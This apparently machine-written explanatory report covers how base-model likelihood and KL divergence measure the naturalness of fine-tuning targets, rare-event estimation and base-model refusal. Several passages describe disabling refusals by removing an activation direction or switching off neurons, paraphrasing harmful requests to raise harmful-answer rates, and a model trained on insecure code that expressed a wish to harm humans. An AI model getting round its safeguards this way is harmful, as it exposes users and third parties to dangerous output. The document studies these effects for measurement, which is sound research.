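# Base-model likelihood and KL divergence as measures of how natural a training target is

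## Pretrained models, fine-tuning and the question of naturalness

During pretraining, a large language model learns to predict text from a very large collection, much of it from the internet. Developers then fine-tune the model toward something they want, such as answering questions or writing code that passes tests. Before fine-tuning, the model already gives some probability, high or vanishingly small, to every response that fine-tuning could teach it. The naturalness of a training target is the extent to which the pretrained model's distribution over responses already contains that target. Two candidate measures of naturalness are the probability that the pretrained model gives the target behavior and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the model before training and the model after it. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ.

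### Probability, one token at a time

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. Software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the response ends. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on fine-tuning, sets out. For a prompt x (the input text) and a response y of T tokens,

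P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1}).

The product of token probabilities shrinks quickly as a response gets longer. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), a tutorial, uses the example of the text "The quick brown fox" and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. If all tokens were equally likely, "jumps" would come next with probability 1/32,000, or about 0.00003. A trained model gives "jumps" a much higher probability, but even if each token in a 200-token response has a probability of 0.8, the whole response has a probability of only about 4 × 10⁻²⁰.

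Logarithms make such numbers manageable because they turn the product into a sum. If a three-token response has token probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its overall probability is 1/64. In base-2 logarithms, with the minus sign dropped, the tokens come to 1, 2 and 3 bits, for a total of 6 bits. Natural logarithms use a unit called the nat, and the same response comes to 0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08 = 4.16 nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits. Each further bit halves the probability, and each further nat divides it by about 2.72. A one-in-a-thousand event is 6.9 nats and a one-in-a-million event is 13.8 nats, so the figure only doubles when the event becomes a thousand times less likely.

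Researchers often treat the model as a policy, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses. Training changes the policy, and both measures of naturalness compare the policy developers want with the one they start from.

### From base model to tuned model

Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, to raise the log-probability of each token that came next in the training text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The product is a base model, which continues text. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, a deadline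 in a gambling law and calendar facts about 2009. According to lecture notes from Columbia University, a likely continuation of a question about the university's founding year is a remark that the writer has wondered about this for a long time, even when the model's parameters store the answer.

Supervised fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller set of prompts paired with responses that demonstrate what developers want. The objective is still to raise the log-probability of the next token. The result depends heavily on the parameters the model starts with. Hewitt and Ma illustrate this in *Finetuning* with a model trained on questions about where universities are. Asked about Pennsylvania State University, which was not among the training questions, a model that started with random parameters might well answer "Philadelphia", which it learned for the University of Pennsylvania. A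 pretrained model is more likely to answer "State College", because it learned the fact in pretraining and fine-tuning only had to teach it to answer such questions.

Reinforcement learning works without demonstrations. The model generates responses, a reward function scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. The reward may come from a second model trained on human preferences, or from a program that checks whether a mathematical answer is right.

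Prompting changes no parameters. The user puts instructions or worked examples into the input, and the model continues the text through ordinary next-token prediction. Slides from Stanford University (2024) describe the version with examples, in-context learning, as a way to specify a task without training updates. *The persona selection model*, an essay by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, reports that Askell and colleagues got a rudimentary assistant out of a base model in 2021 with a prompt of fourteen earlier conversations in which the assistant behaves helpfully. Given such a prompt, a helpful reply is the most probable continuation.

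### Near and remote targets

Polite, helpful answering thus seems to lie close to the base model, since fourteen examples are enough to bring it out and fine-tuning only has to make it appear without them. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) puts much of instruction following, formatting and style in this class, because the base model can already produce the behavior reliably and training mainly stabilizes it. Other targets have no counterpart in the base model. For instance, Anthropic's models call outside tools through a special syntax, and the company's essay on personas (the characters a model can produce) notes that no persona from pretraining knows this syntax.

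In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) measured the mean probability that models gave to the training answers before being fine-tuned on them. For mathematics, it was 0.81 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 0.76 with LLaMA-3.1-8B. It was about 0.50 for medical reasoning and about 0.01 for puzzles in "figfonts" (large letters drawn with ordinary keyboard characters), which the pretraining data did not contain.

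How likely a target is under the base model seems to affect which training objective works best. On mathematics, Li and colleagues got better results with an objective that largely ignores tokens to which the model assigns low probability. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 36.5% on five tests with this objective, against 22.7% with the standard one. The standard objective did better on the figfont puzzles, and the choice made little difference on medical questions.

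In their results, LLaMA-3.1-8B had a mean probability of 0.76 on the mathematical training answers but averaged below 1% on the tests before fine-tuning. Some of that gap may come from answers in a form that the tests did not accept. Even so, a model can assign high probability to nearly every token of a good solution and still almost never produce one, so it matters a lot what one measures the probability of.

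Prior likelihood is the probability of the behavior as a whole. To estimate it, researchers give the model, before training, the prompts on which the behavior should appear and count how often it does. "Prior" comes from Bayesian statistics, where it means a probability before new evidence arrives. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) treats the pretrained model as a prior and human preferences as the evidence that updates it.

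KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution over responses must move before the behavior appears as often as developers require. Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, describes it colloquially as the "optimization distance" that training covers, but cautions that it is not a true metric. Hewitt and Ma discuss measuring how far the parameters move, but this treats every parameter alike, though some may need to move a lot and others hardly at all.

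The two measures should agree much of the time, since a model has to change a lot to do regularly what it used to do once in a million tries. They can still disagree, because a real training run may change the model much more than the target requires.

### Four things to predict

A measure of naturalness is worth having if it helps someone who is planning a training run. That person would want to know in advance

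- how much training the target needs,
- whether training will reach it at all,
- what else will change in the model on the way, and
- whether a prompt would have done as well.

Rarer behaviors may generally need more training, but a low measured rate can be misleading. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) reports fine-tuning models to show arbitrary traits, such as naming the owl as a favorite animal. The traits had a measured rate of 0% beforehand, and 1,000 question-and-answer pairs were enough to raise it. A measured rate of 0% in a limited sample could mean that the true rate is one in several hundred or practically zero, and these starting points are far apart on a logarithmic scale.

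Training may also fail to reach the target. *AgentHabit* (2026), a study of how AI agents go about everyday tasks, tried to give the model Gemma 4 12B the habits of another model by fine-tuning it on records of that model's work. Gemma's habits barely changed. Their similarity to the original profile was 0.908 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.932 after training on preferences between responses. This result covers one model and one kind of data, so the failure may be due to the training setup rather than the distance between the original model and the target.

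There is more evidence on side effects. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained language models on 1,320 unusual texts, one at a time. One text associated joy with the color vermilion. After training on it, a model also gave vermilion as the color of sand, polluted water and human skin. This kind of spillover occurred when the model had given the text's keyword a probability below roughly one in a thousand before training, with very little above that threshold. The pattern held across three model families.

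Familiar material also seems to survive later training better. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) took a version of the open model OLMo-2-7B that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, trained it further on chemistry texts, and then checked 50,000 examples from the earlier fine-tuning. The model forgot most on the examples that the base model had given the lowest probability.

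*Behavioral Couplings*, however, reports a side effect of fine-tuning that a measure based only on the target's own probability would not have detected. The researchers first gave some models a preliminary round of training that linked two traits but left both at or near 0%. Fine-tuning these models on one trait then raised the other as well. Models without the preliminary round showed both traits at similar rates before fine-tuning, but the same fine-tuning raised only the trait it targeted.

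Prompting was only partly effective in *AgentHabit*. The researchers instructed two Gemma models to adopt the habit they showed least on each of 23 dimensions. The average rate rose from 3.6% to 23.0% in the larger model and from 3.3% to 21.5% in the smaller one. These were more than sixfold increases, but the models still failed to show the requested habit over three-quarters of the time. *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice* (2025) reports a worse result for prompting. Asking an open model for a natural, conversational tone did not make its answers similarly conversational, whereas fine-tuning quickly did. Most people would have expected a conversational tone to come easily to a language model, which is a reason to measure how natural a target is instead of guessing.

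### Natural, desirable and reachable

A behavior can be natural to a base model and still be undesirable, because the model imitates its training text, which includes much that nobody wants from an assistant. Korbak lists insults, threats, private details repeated word for word, and falsehoods that people state confidently online. *The persona selection model* makes the same point about characters: pretraining leaves open whether the assistant in a dialogue is helpful, rude or manipulative. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code and found that it then expressed a wish to harm humans. *The persona selection model* argues that the code was evidence for a malicious character, and that the model had already learned such characters in pretraining. If that is right, a harmful behavior can be natural enough for training to bring it out by accident.

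An unnatural target can still be reachable. Developers train models to use tool-calling syntax that no pretrained persona has mastered. Hewitt and Ma give the example of a model pretrained mostly on English text and then fine-tuned to translate into Tamil. Its output distribution has to change greatly, but the English pretraining still helps because the network's internal representations carry over. Reachability also depends on the training method and budget, which naturalness doesn't take into account. Supervised fine-tuning can train a model on a response it would never have written, while reinforcement learning needs the model to produce something worth rewarding first. The same rare response may therefore be easy to instill with demonstrations but infeasible to instill with rewards, even though it is equally natural in both cases.

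## The probability a base model gives to a behavior

A behavior such as refusing a harmful request takes in a huge number of possible responses, from a curt "I can't help with that" to a page of moral explanation. The prior likelihood of the behavior is the total probability of all of them. Write π₀ for the model before training, D for a stated distribution of prompts, and B(x) for the set of responses to a prompt x that count as the behavior. Then

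prior likelihood = the average, over prompts x from D, of Σ π₀(y | x), summing over all y in B(x).

The probability a base model gives to a behavior is the chance that a single sampled response to a randomly chosen prompt shows the behavior. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance for one particular prompt that prompt's elicitation probability.

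Prior likelihood is an average over prompts, so it doesn't show how a behavior's probability is spread across them. A behavior with probability 0.5 on one prompt in a hundred and almost zero on the others has a prior likelihood of 0.005, and so does a behavior with probability 0.005 on every prompt. A developer who wants the behavior on every prompt must change the model much more when the behavior starts out concentrated on a few.

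### Prompts, counting rule and format

Measuring the probability that a base model gives to a behavior such as refusal or toxicity requires first choosing the prompts, a rule for what counts as the behavior, and the text that surrounds each prompt.

The choice of prompts matters even when they all ask for the same thing. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, then estimated how likely several chat models were to answer each version harmfully. One request asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. For the model Phi-4, the estimate was 5 × 10⁻¹² with the original wording and 1.5 × 10⁻³, about 300 million times higher, with the paraphrase that had the highest estimate. That paraphrase is the most extreme of 25, but shifts of several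 orders of magnitude were common. The paraphrase would account for almost all of an average over the two wordings.

The rule for what counts as the behavior is often a threshold on a score. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, used a toxicity classifier to score stories by TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories. On a prompt about a rhinoceros in a forest, the probability of a toxic story was 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ with the threshold at 5 and 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ with the threshold at 3, and neither threshold is the correct one. Researchers often detect refusals by searching for stock phrases, but *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports that a language model judge recognized refusals better than keyword matching did.

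Prompt format matters especially for base models, because they continue whatever text they receive. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) gave base models the instruction with nothing before it and described them as not refusing harmful requests. Base models can refuse, however, when labels mark one speaker as the user and the next as the assistant. A commenter on *Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 post by Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, reported that the base model Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests with such labels, and 100% with an added preamble about a curious user and a helpful, polite AI assistant. The most useful format for predicting what training will do is probably the one that training will use, since the updates start from the model's behavior in that format.

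### Ways of measuring it

The most direct way to estimate a behavior's prior likelihood is to sample responses and calculate the share that show the behavior. A person or a judge model can classify the responses, or they can be matched against a list of phrases. Classification errors distort the estimate most when the behavior is rare. If a judge wrongly flags one response in a hundred, a behavior that occurs once in ten thousand responses will seem to occur about 1% of the time.

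Many evaluations also replace sampling with greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step and so gives one fixed response per prompt. This measures the share of prompts on which that response shows the behavior, which can be far from the average probability. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. Its greedy response was harmful for 1.6% of them, but when they drew 10,000 samples per request, at least one response was harmful for 74.0%.

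When the possible answers are few and fixed, a researcher can compare their log-probabilities without sampling anything. Jones and colleagues did this with multiple-choice questions that offered two actions, one of which would, for example, increase the model's power. Researchers could also use the method for a false belief they want to implant, with a true and a false statement as the options. The method estimates the model's preference between the options, P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)), not how often the model would produce either of them unprompted. If A has a probability of 10⁻¹² and B one of 10⁻¹⁴, the estimated preference for A is 99%, although the model would almost never write it. Jones and colleagues caution that answers to multiple-choice questions might not reflect behavior on open-ended prompts.

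Another shortcut is to score only how responses begin. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) estimates refusal from 22 opening phrases. The probabilities of such phrases add up to the exact chance that a response starts with one of them, if no phrase on the list is the beginning of another. In five safety-tuned models this chance was between 0.52 and 0.92, and fine-tuning on harmful data cut it to between 0.03 and 0.07. The measure misses refusals worded differently and counts responses that apologize and then comply as refusals.

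The method that requires the least compute is to calculate the sequence likelihood of one text that demonstrates the behavior, which takes a single pass through the model. Li and colleagues' figures for training answers use a version of this that averages over tokens. The text is only one member of B(x), so its sequence likelihood is a lower bound on the probability of the behavior. The bound is usually very loose, because sequence likelihood shrinks with length and leaves out every paraphrase.

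Jones and colleagues used several of these measures on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. They computed the probability of one fixed sentence that reveals the instructions, and the probability of its key word given the words before it. The key word's probability is higher because it is calculated as if the model had already written the start of the sentence. They thought that sampling many responses and counting those that contain the key word anywhere came closer to what they wanted to measure, but this takes far more computation, so they used it only in a smaller experiment.

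### Behaviors too rare to sample

If a behavior has probability p, the chance that it never appears in n samples is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). A behavior of probability 10⁻⁵ has a 99% chance of never appearing in 1,000 samples. A count of zero puts the probability below about 3/n with 95% confidence, but does not distinguish between smaller values. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives the example of 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻²⁰. Both would give a count of zero in any practical sample, but their negative log-probabilities are 23 and 46 nats. Even a few occurrences leave much uncertainty, since ten in 10,000 samples are compatible with any true rate from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

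Current work on estimating such probabilities in language models began with Wu and Hilton's paper. They studied small models with one, two or four layers that always output their top-ranked token, so the only randomness came from the input. They tested methods for estimating how often a random input would make a particular token rank first. They measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion runs per case, chose tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and gave each estimation method about 65,000 runs.

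One family of methods, importance sampling, draws inputs from an altered distribution q in which the rare output is more common, and corrects for the alteration afterwards:

P(output) = the average, over inputs x from q, of (p(x) / q(x)) × (1 if the output occurs, 0 if not).

Here p is the original distribution. If q makes an input a thousand times more common than p does, an occurrence of the output on that input gets a weight of 1/1,000. The alternative, activation extrapolation, uses the model's internal activations instead of searching for inputs that trigger the output. Its best version splits the final activations into two components, assumes that the components vary independently, and recombines them across samples, so 65,000 real samples yield more than four billion artificial ones.

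Importance sampling was more accurate. In the four-layer model, the better of its two variants had a mean squared error of 2.8 on a natural-log scale, so a typical estimate was off by a factor of about five. Guessing the same constant for every token, which is roughly the best that ordinary sampling can do at these probabilities, was off by a factor of about 14. These results overstate how accurate the methods would be in practice, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates with a curve fitted to known true probabilities, which someone with a real problem would not have.

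Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, make this criticism and score the methods on the same benchmark without the adjustment. Importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens because it found no input that triggered them, while extrapolation tended to overestimate. Their own method approaches the rare event in stages that are each common enough to sample. For example, five stages that each succeed one time in ten give a probability of 10⁻⁵. Its estimates were less biased than those from extrapolation but varied more from token to token. Which of these two methods scored better depended on how heavily the scoring penalized underestimates.

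A behavior is usually a property of a whole response, and later work estimates the probability of such properties. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a small story model writes text that is very hard to read. They repeatedly cut a story at some point, let the model rewrite the rest, and accept or reject the new version according to a rule that favors unusual scores. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate how often a chat model gives harmful answers. They push the model's activations toward harmfulness, sample from the altered model, and reweight the results to match the original. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴.

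Liu and colleagues sample only from the original model. At intervals they pause the half-written responses, copy the ones that seem headed for the rare behavior, drop some of the others, and adjust the responses' weights so that the total probability stays the same. For one prompt, they used about a million ordinary samples to estimate the probability of a toxic story at 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. One version of their method averaged 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ over 40 runs of 14,336 samples each. The two estimates are close, but individual runs varied by ±2.00 × 10⁻⁵, more than the probability itself, so a single run could be badly wrong. The estimate from ordinary sampling is also uncertain, because it rests on about 13 toxic stories.

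Their approach has an advantage when researchers are unsure what should count as the behavior. When they lowered the toxicity threshold from 5 to 3 and reused the old samples, their estimates were within 1% to 14% of the reference. Methods that sampled from a distribution built for the old threshold were off by about 60%.

Jones and colleagues forecast how high the elicitation probability gets on the most susceptible prompt in a set far larger than any tested. They convert each prompt's probability p into the score −log(−log p). Among the highest-scoring prompts, this score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores in an evaluation set and extend it. In forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the estimates for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of set sizes, the share was 72%.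 Two of the four models in this test were base models.

These forecasts assume that future prompts resemble the tested ones, and Jones and colleagues checked them over at most three orders of magnitude. They are also for the behavior's highest probability on any prompt, not its average across prompts. A behavior can have a negligible prior likelihood and still be common on some prompt that nobody has tried.

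### Refusal in base models

Refusal is frequent enough in base models that a hundred prompts give a usable estimate. Kissane and colleagues gave the base models Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. They had to find a prompt format for each model. The format of Qwen's chat version worked for Qwen, but Gemma mostly repeated the request or produced nonsense until they changed the labels. For LLaMA, they left out the preamble that its chat version normally receives, to avoid hinting at the desired behavior. They used greedy decoding and counted a response as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry".

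On average, the base models refused 48% of harmful requests and their chat versions refused 90%. Both refused 3% of harmless requests. By this measure, refusal is a very natural target. Chat training less than doubled the refusal rate on harmful requests, which is a small change in KL terms if the probability of refusal is spread evenly over those requests. The low rate on harmless requests shows that the base models already distinguished between the two kinds.

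As Kissane and colleagues say themselves, the exact figure deserves less weight, since small edits to a prompt can change a base model's output considerably. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested other base models on a different set of harmful requests. Llama-3-8B refused 48% of them, Qwen-2.5-7B 35% and Mistral-7B 16%. On yet another set, Mistral-7B complied with 42% of harmful requests, so much of its output is probably neither refusal nor compliance.

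Experiments on the models' internals also suggest that refusal exists before chat training. Arditi and colleagues found a direction in the activations of chat models that controls refusal. Kissane and colleagues removed the corresponding direction from the Qwen and Gemma base models, and refusals almost disappeared. When they added it instead, the base models refused more than 88% of harmful requests. Yu and colleagues stopped refusals in all three of their base models by switching off less than 1% of the neurons. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a neuron in Qwen base models that largely separates harmful from harmless prompts.

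Researchers disagree about why a model that has only learned to continue text would refuse anything. One explanation is that its training text includes chatbot output. Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 came out after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and many of their refusals look like a chat model's. LLaMA 1 is a useful test of this explanation because its web data is older than ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, but in short, blunt statements, whereas its chat version moralized at length. Removing the refusal direction did not stop the base model from refusing.

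In a comment on the post, Lawrence Chan proposed that deliberate choices about the pretraining data affect base models' refusals more than stray chatbot text does. Google had filtered Gemma 2's data to remove "unwanted or unsafe utterances". Filtering out compliant answers to harmful requests would leave refusals as a larger share of the data. The data for Qwen2, the successor to the Qwen model in the experiment, included text by earlier Qwen models and examples of instruction following. Chan later withdrew the comment because of LLaMA 1's refusals, but still thought it plausible that filtering largely explains how fluently newer base models refuse.

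Neither explanation accounts for LLaMA 1 or Pythia. Pythia's pretraining data is public, and one commenter could find no examples of such refusals in it. Another commenter suggested that assistants in ordinary text often decline harmful instructions, and that a base model would predict fewer scruples in a "henchman". That would fit the rise in Pythia's refusal rate from 13% to 100% after a preamble about a polite assistant. The counting rule may also inflate the rates of these older models. Many of Pythia's refusals with the preamble, and some of LLaMA 1's after steering, were what Kissane and colleagues call "incompetent" refusals, in which the model responds that it does not understand or cannot help. Some tendency to refuse probably comes from human text, and chatbot text and filtering probably made refusals more fluent and perhaps more frequent.

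Later experiments confirm that pretraining data can have such effects. For *Safety Pretraining* (2025), researchers rewrote harmful web pages as dialogues in which one speaker refuses, and added these to the pretraining data. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that adding regular reflections on safety to pretraining reduced the success rate of attacks on a base model from 9.9% to 1.0%, before any fine-tuning. These results do not show what happened in Gemma or Qwen. A direct test would pretrain one copy of a model on web text from before ChatGPT's release and another on text from after it. Both kinds of text are available because Common Crawl, the web archive that *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* examines for AI-written text, has published regular scans since 2008.

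A developer fine-tuning a particular base model can ignore the dispute, because training starts from whatever probability that model has, but it matters when applying the figure to other models. If a 48% refusal rate comes largely from chatbot transcripts in the training data, it is a poor guide to how natural refusal would be for a model trained only on human writing.

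## Where the likelihood of a string misjudges a behavior

Scoring one written refusal is much cheaper than sampling and classifying many responses, so it is a tempting way to estimate how often a base model refuses. An exact formula connects the probability of the one text with the probability of the behavior. If the response y belongs to B, the set of responses that count as the behavior, then

−log π₀(y | x) = −log π₀(B | x) − log π₀(y | x, B).

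The left-hand side is the string's negative log-probability in nats. The first term on the right is the negative log-probability of the behavior, and the last is that of this particular response given the behavior. If a model refuses half the time and a given refusal has a negative log-probability of 100 nats, refusing accounts for 0.7 of them and the exact wording for 99.3. Using a string's likelihood to estimate the behavior's probability therefore makes the target look less natural than it is. The usual corrections, averaging over tokens or scoring only part of the response, can make a target look more natural than it is.

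### Length

An ordinary 200-token answer with an average surprisal of 0.5 nats per token has a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The model would almost never write that exact answer again, but its typical answers of that length are about equally improbable. A 20-token refusal with the same average surprisal has a probability of e⁻¹⁰. Judged by sequence likelihood, this refusal is e⁹⁰ times as natural as a 200-token one, even if the model usually refuses at length.

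The surprisal (negative log-probability) of a typical response depends mainly on its length and on how many plausible continuations the prompt allows. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) explain that the average surprisal per token of a long sampled response is close to the average entropy of the next-token distributions along the way. Entropy is the average surprisal of a sample from a distribution, so it is high when many tokens are plausible. They convert it into a branching factor, the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same entropy. On story writing, the branching factor was 4.05 for one base model and 2.35 after supervised fine-tuning, or 1.40 and 0.85 nats per token. A typical 200-token story would therefore have a surprisal of about 280 nats if sampled from and scored by the base model, and 171 if sampled from and scored by the tuned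 one. The full values would be higher, because Yang and colleagues sampled only from the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of each distribution.

One correction is to subtract the negative log-likelihood of a typical response of the same length to the same prompt from that of the text. The difference shows whether the text is unusual for the model, but it is too noisy to give the probability of a behavior. If the negative log-likelihoods of tokens vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 nat, the total for 200 tokens has a standard deviation of about 14 nats. The log-probabilities of a behavior with probability 1/2 and one with probability 1/1,000 differ by only 6.2 nats.

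### Many wordings for one behavior

A behavior's probability is spread over many texts, even among responses of the same length. If an answer has 30 places where either of two words is equally likely, it has about a billion versions, and the log-probability of each version is 20.8 nats lower than that of all the versions together.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in *Surface Form Competition*, using multiple-choice tests, where researchers often take the most probable option as the model's answer. In one example, which asks for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 ranks "USA" above "Canada". If "USA" is replaced with "U.S. of A.", "Canada" ranks higher, because most of the right answer's probability goes to common names for the country that are not among the options.

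Their correction uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares the answer's probability after the question with its probability after a short neutral prompt x₀ from the same domain:

PMI = log P(y | x) − log P(y | x₀).

For the sentence "The bar closed because", the neutral prompt is "because". GPT-3 gives the continuation "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, so a trivial change makes the string about 55 times less likely. Holtzman and colleagues also reversed the sentence and scored the bar's closing after each reason. The log-probability was about −12 both times, because the scored text no longer varied. PMI approximates this reversal for tests in which the question and answer cannot be swapped.

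PMI did best or tied for best on 10 of the 16 test sets with the largest GPT-3 model. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, it raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0%. On HellaSwag, where the wrong options are sentences that are odd even out of context, PMI scored 53.5%, below both plain probability (57.6%) and average log-probability per token (77.2%).

PMI is a ratio, so as a measure of naturalness it has the same limitation as a comparison between two fixed options. An answer with a PMI of 5 nats is about 150 times more likely after the question than after the neutral prompt, but its probability after the question could still be one in a billion.

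In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) add up the absolute probabilities of the listed options. The remainder is the most probability that unlisted synonyms could have. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35. Even if the remaining 0.10 all belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the total for "puddle" would be only 0.45, and the model would still choose "whirlpool bath".

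The simplest way to raise the total probability a model assigns to the answer options is to list them in the prompt. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, listing the options without the question raised this total from about 0% to 67% on average. Accuracy differed by only six percentage points and stayed near the 25% expected from guessing. Adding the question then raised the total by about 3 points and accuracy by 12. For two base models, GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, accuracy tended to be lower with prompts that led the model to assign more probability to the options, with a rank correlation of −0.84 on MMLU. Scoring by pointwise mutual information (PMI) generally reduced accuracy for the strongest models, which were instruction-tuned.

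A prompt can therefore greatly change the total probability of the options while barely affecting the model's preference among them. If the prompt mentions the training target, a high probability for that target may show only that the model is repeating text from the prompt.

The proper fix is to estimate the prior likelihood of the behavior itself by sampling responses and classifying them. This doesn't require a list of wordings, which helps because, as Wiegreffe and colleagues note, researchers rarely know every synonym even for short answers. The estimate still depends on which responses the classifier counts as the same behavior.

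### Missing context

Some behaviors are rare by default and almost certain after a short instruction. A base model that reads a question about cooking will hardly ever answer in verse, but it may well do so if the text before the answer asks for a poem. Its overall probability of answering in verse is a sum over the contexts c that the text might belong to:

π₀(B | x) = Σ P(c | x) × π₀(B | x, c), summing over all contexts c.

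Suppose that the model gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 to the question being part of a text in which someone wants verse, and that it answers in verse 95% of the time in such texts. In all other texts, it does so once in a million times. The sum is

0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.9999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.000096,

which is 9.25 nats. An instruction that makes the first context certain cuts this to 0.05 nats. Nearly all of the original cost was for the context, and very little was for writing verse.

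A different behavior, such as solving a puzzle that the model can solve only by luck, might have a probability of 0.000096 in every context. On the default prompt, it is exactly as rare as answering in verse, and 1,000 samples would probably contain neither. But a developer can instruct the model to answer in verse, collect as many good examples as needed, and fine-tune the model on them with the instruction removed. No instruction would make the model more likely to solve the puzzle. A researcher who measured only the default rate would wrongly think that both targets were equally far from the model's existing abilities.

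The sum is an identity if the contexts are text that the model might write before its answer, but only an interpretation if they are unobserved beliefs about what kind of document it is continuing. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) gives the interpretation some support. Its model of belief treats each example in a prompt as evidence for a concept, and it fits how behavior changes as examples accumulate. For instance, if a behavior had prior odds of 1 in 10,000 (−9.2 nats in log odds) and each example added 2 nats, its probability would be about 23% after four examples, 69% after five and 94% after six. The measured curves are also S-shaped, but each example adds less evidence than the one before.

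Short prompts can change probabilities even more drastically. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) used automatic search to find prompts that would make a chosen token the model's top prediction for what comes next in a Wikipedia passage. In three models with 7 to 40 billion parameters, prompts of at most ten tokens did this for the actual next token at least 97% of the time. Four or fewer prompt tokens were enough for some of the tokens the model had rated least likely. They conclude that a low prior likelihood does not rule out an output.

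This does not make every output natural, because the sum weights each context by its probability. With a vocabulary of 32,000 equally likely tokens, a particular string of ten tokens has a probability of about e⁻¹⁰⁴, so a behavior that depends on such a string gains practically no probability from it. Verse gains more, because people often write plain requests for it.

Researchers can address this by measuring the behavior both with and without a stated, ordinary instruction, and by reporting how they weighted the prompts in any average. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents RARETRAP, a method that makes the weighting explicit by fixing a distribution over prompts. It works on proprietary models through their public interfaces. Its estimates agreed closely with direct sampling where both were possible, but its accuracy for rarer behaviors is still unconfirmed.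 It is also unclear which distribution to choose, since nobody has a complete list of the contexts in which a model might show a behavior.

### One decisive token in a long answer

Dividing a string's negative log-likelihood by its number of tokens removes the penalty for length, but it also makes the score insensitive to single choices. A target can then look closer to the base model's behavior than it is. For example, suppose a 500-token answer averages 0.50 nats per token, and changing one word makes it recommend the opposite course of action and adds 10 nats to the total. The average rises only to 0.52 nats per token. Perplexity, the exponential of this average and a standard measure of how well a model predicts a text, rises from 1.65 to 1.68. Yet the model is about 22,000 times less likely to produce the changed answer than the original.

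In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove an extreme version of this for copying strings of zeros and ones. Their theorem applies to most current language model architectures when the model always outputs its top-ranked token. If such a model copies one string of unlimited length with complete confidence, there are other strings that it copies wrongly even though their average negative log-likelihood per token approaches zero. They tested this on Gemma 3 4B with a string of 0s and the same string ending in a 1. As the strings got longer, the probability of copying the final 1 correctly collapsed, while the perplexities of the two strings converged.

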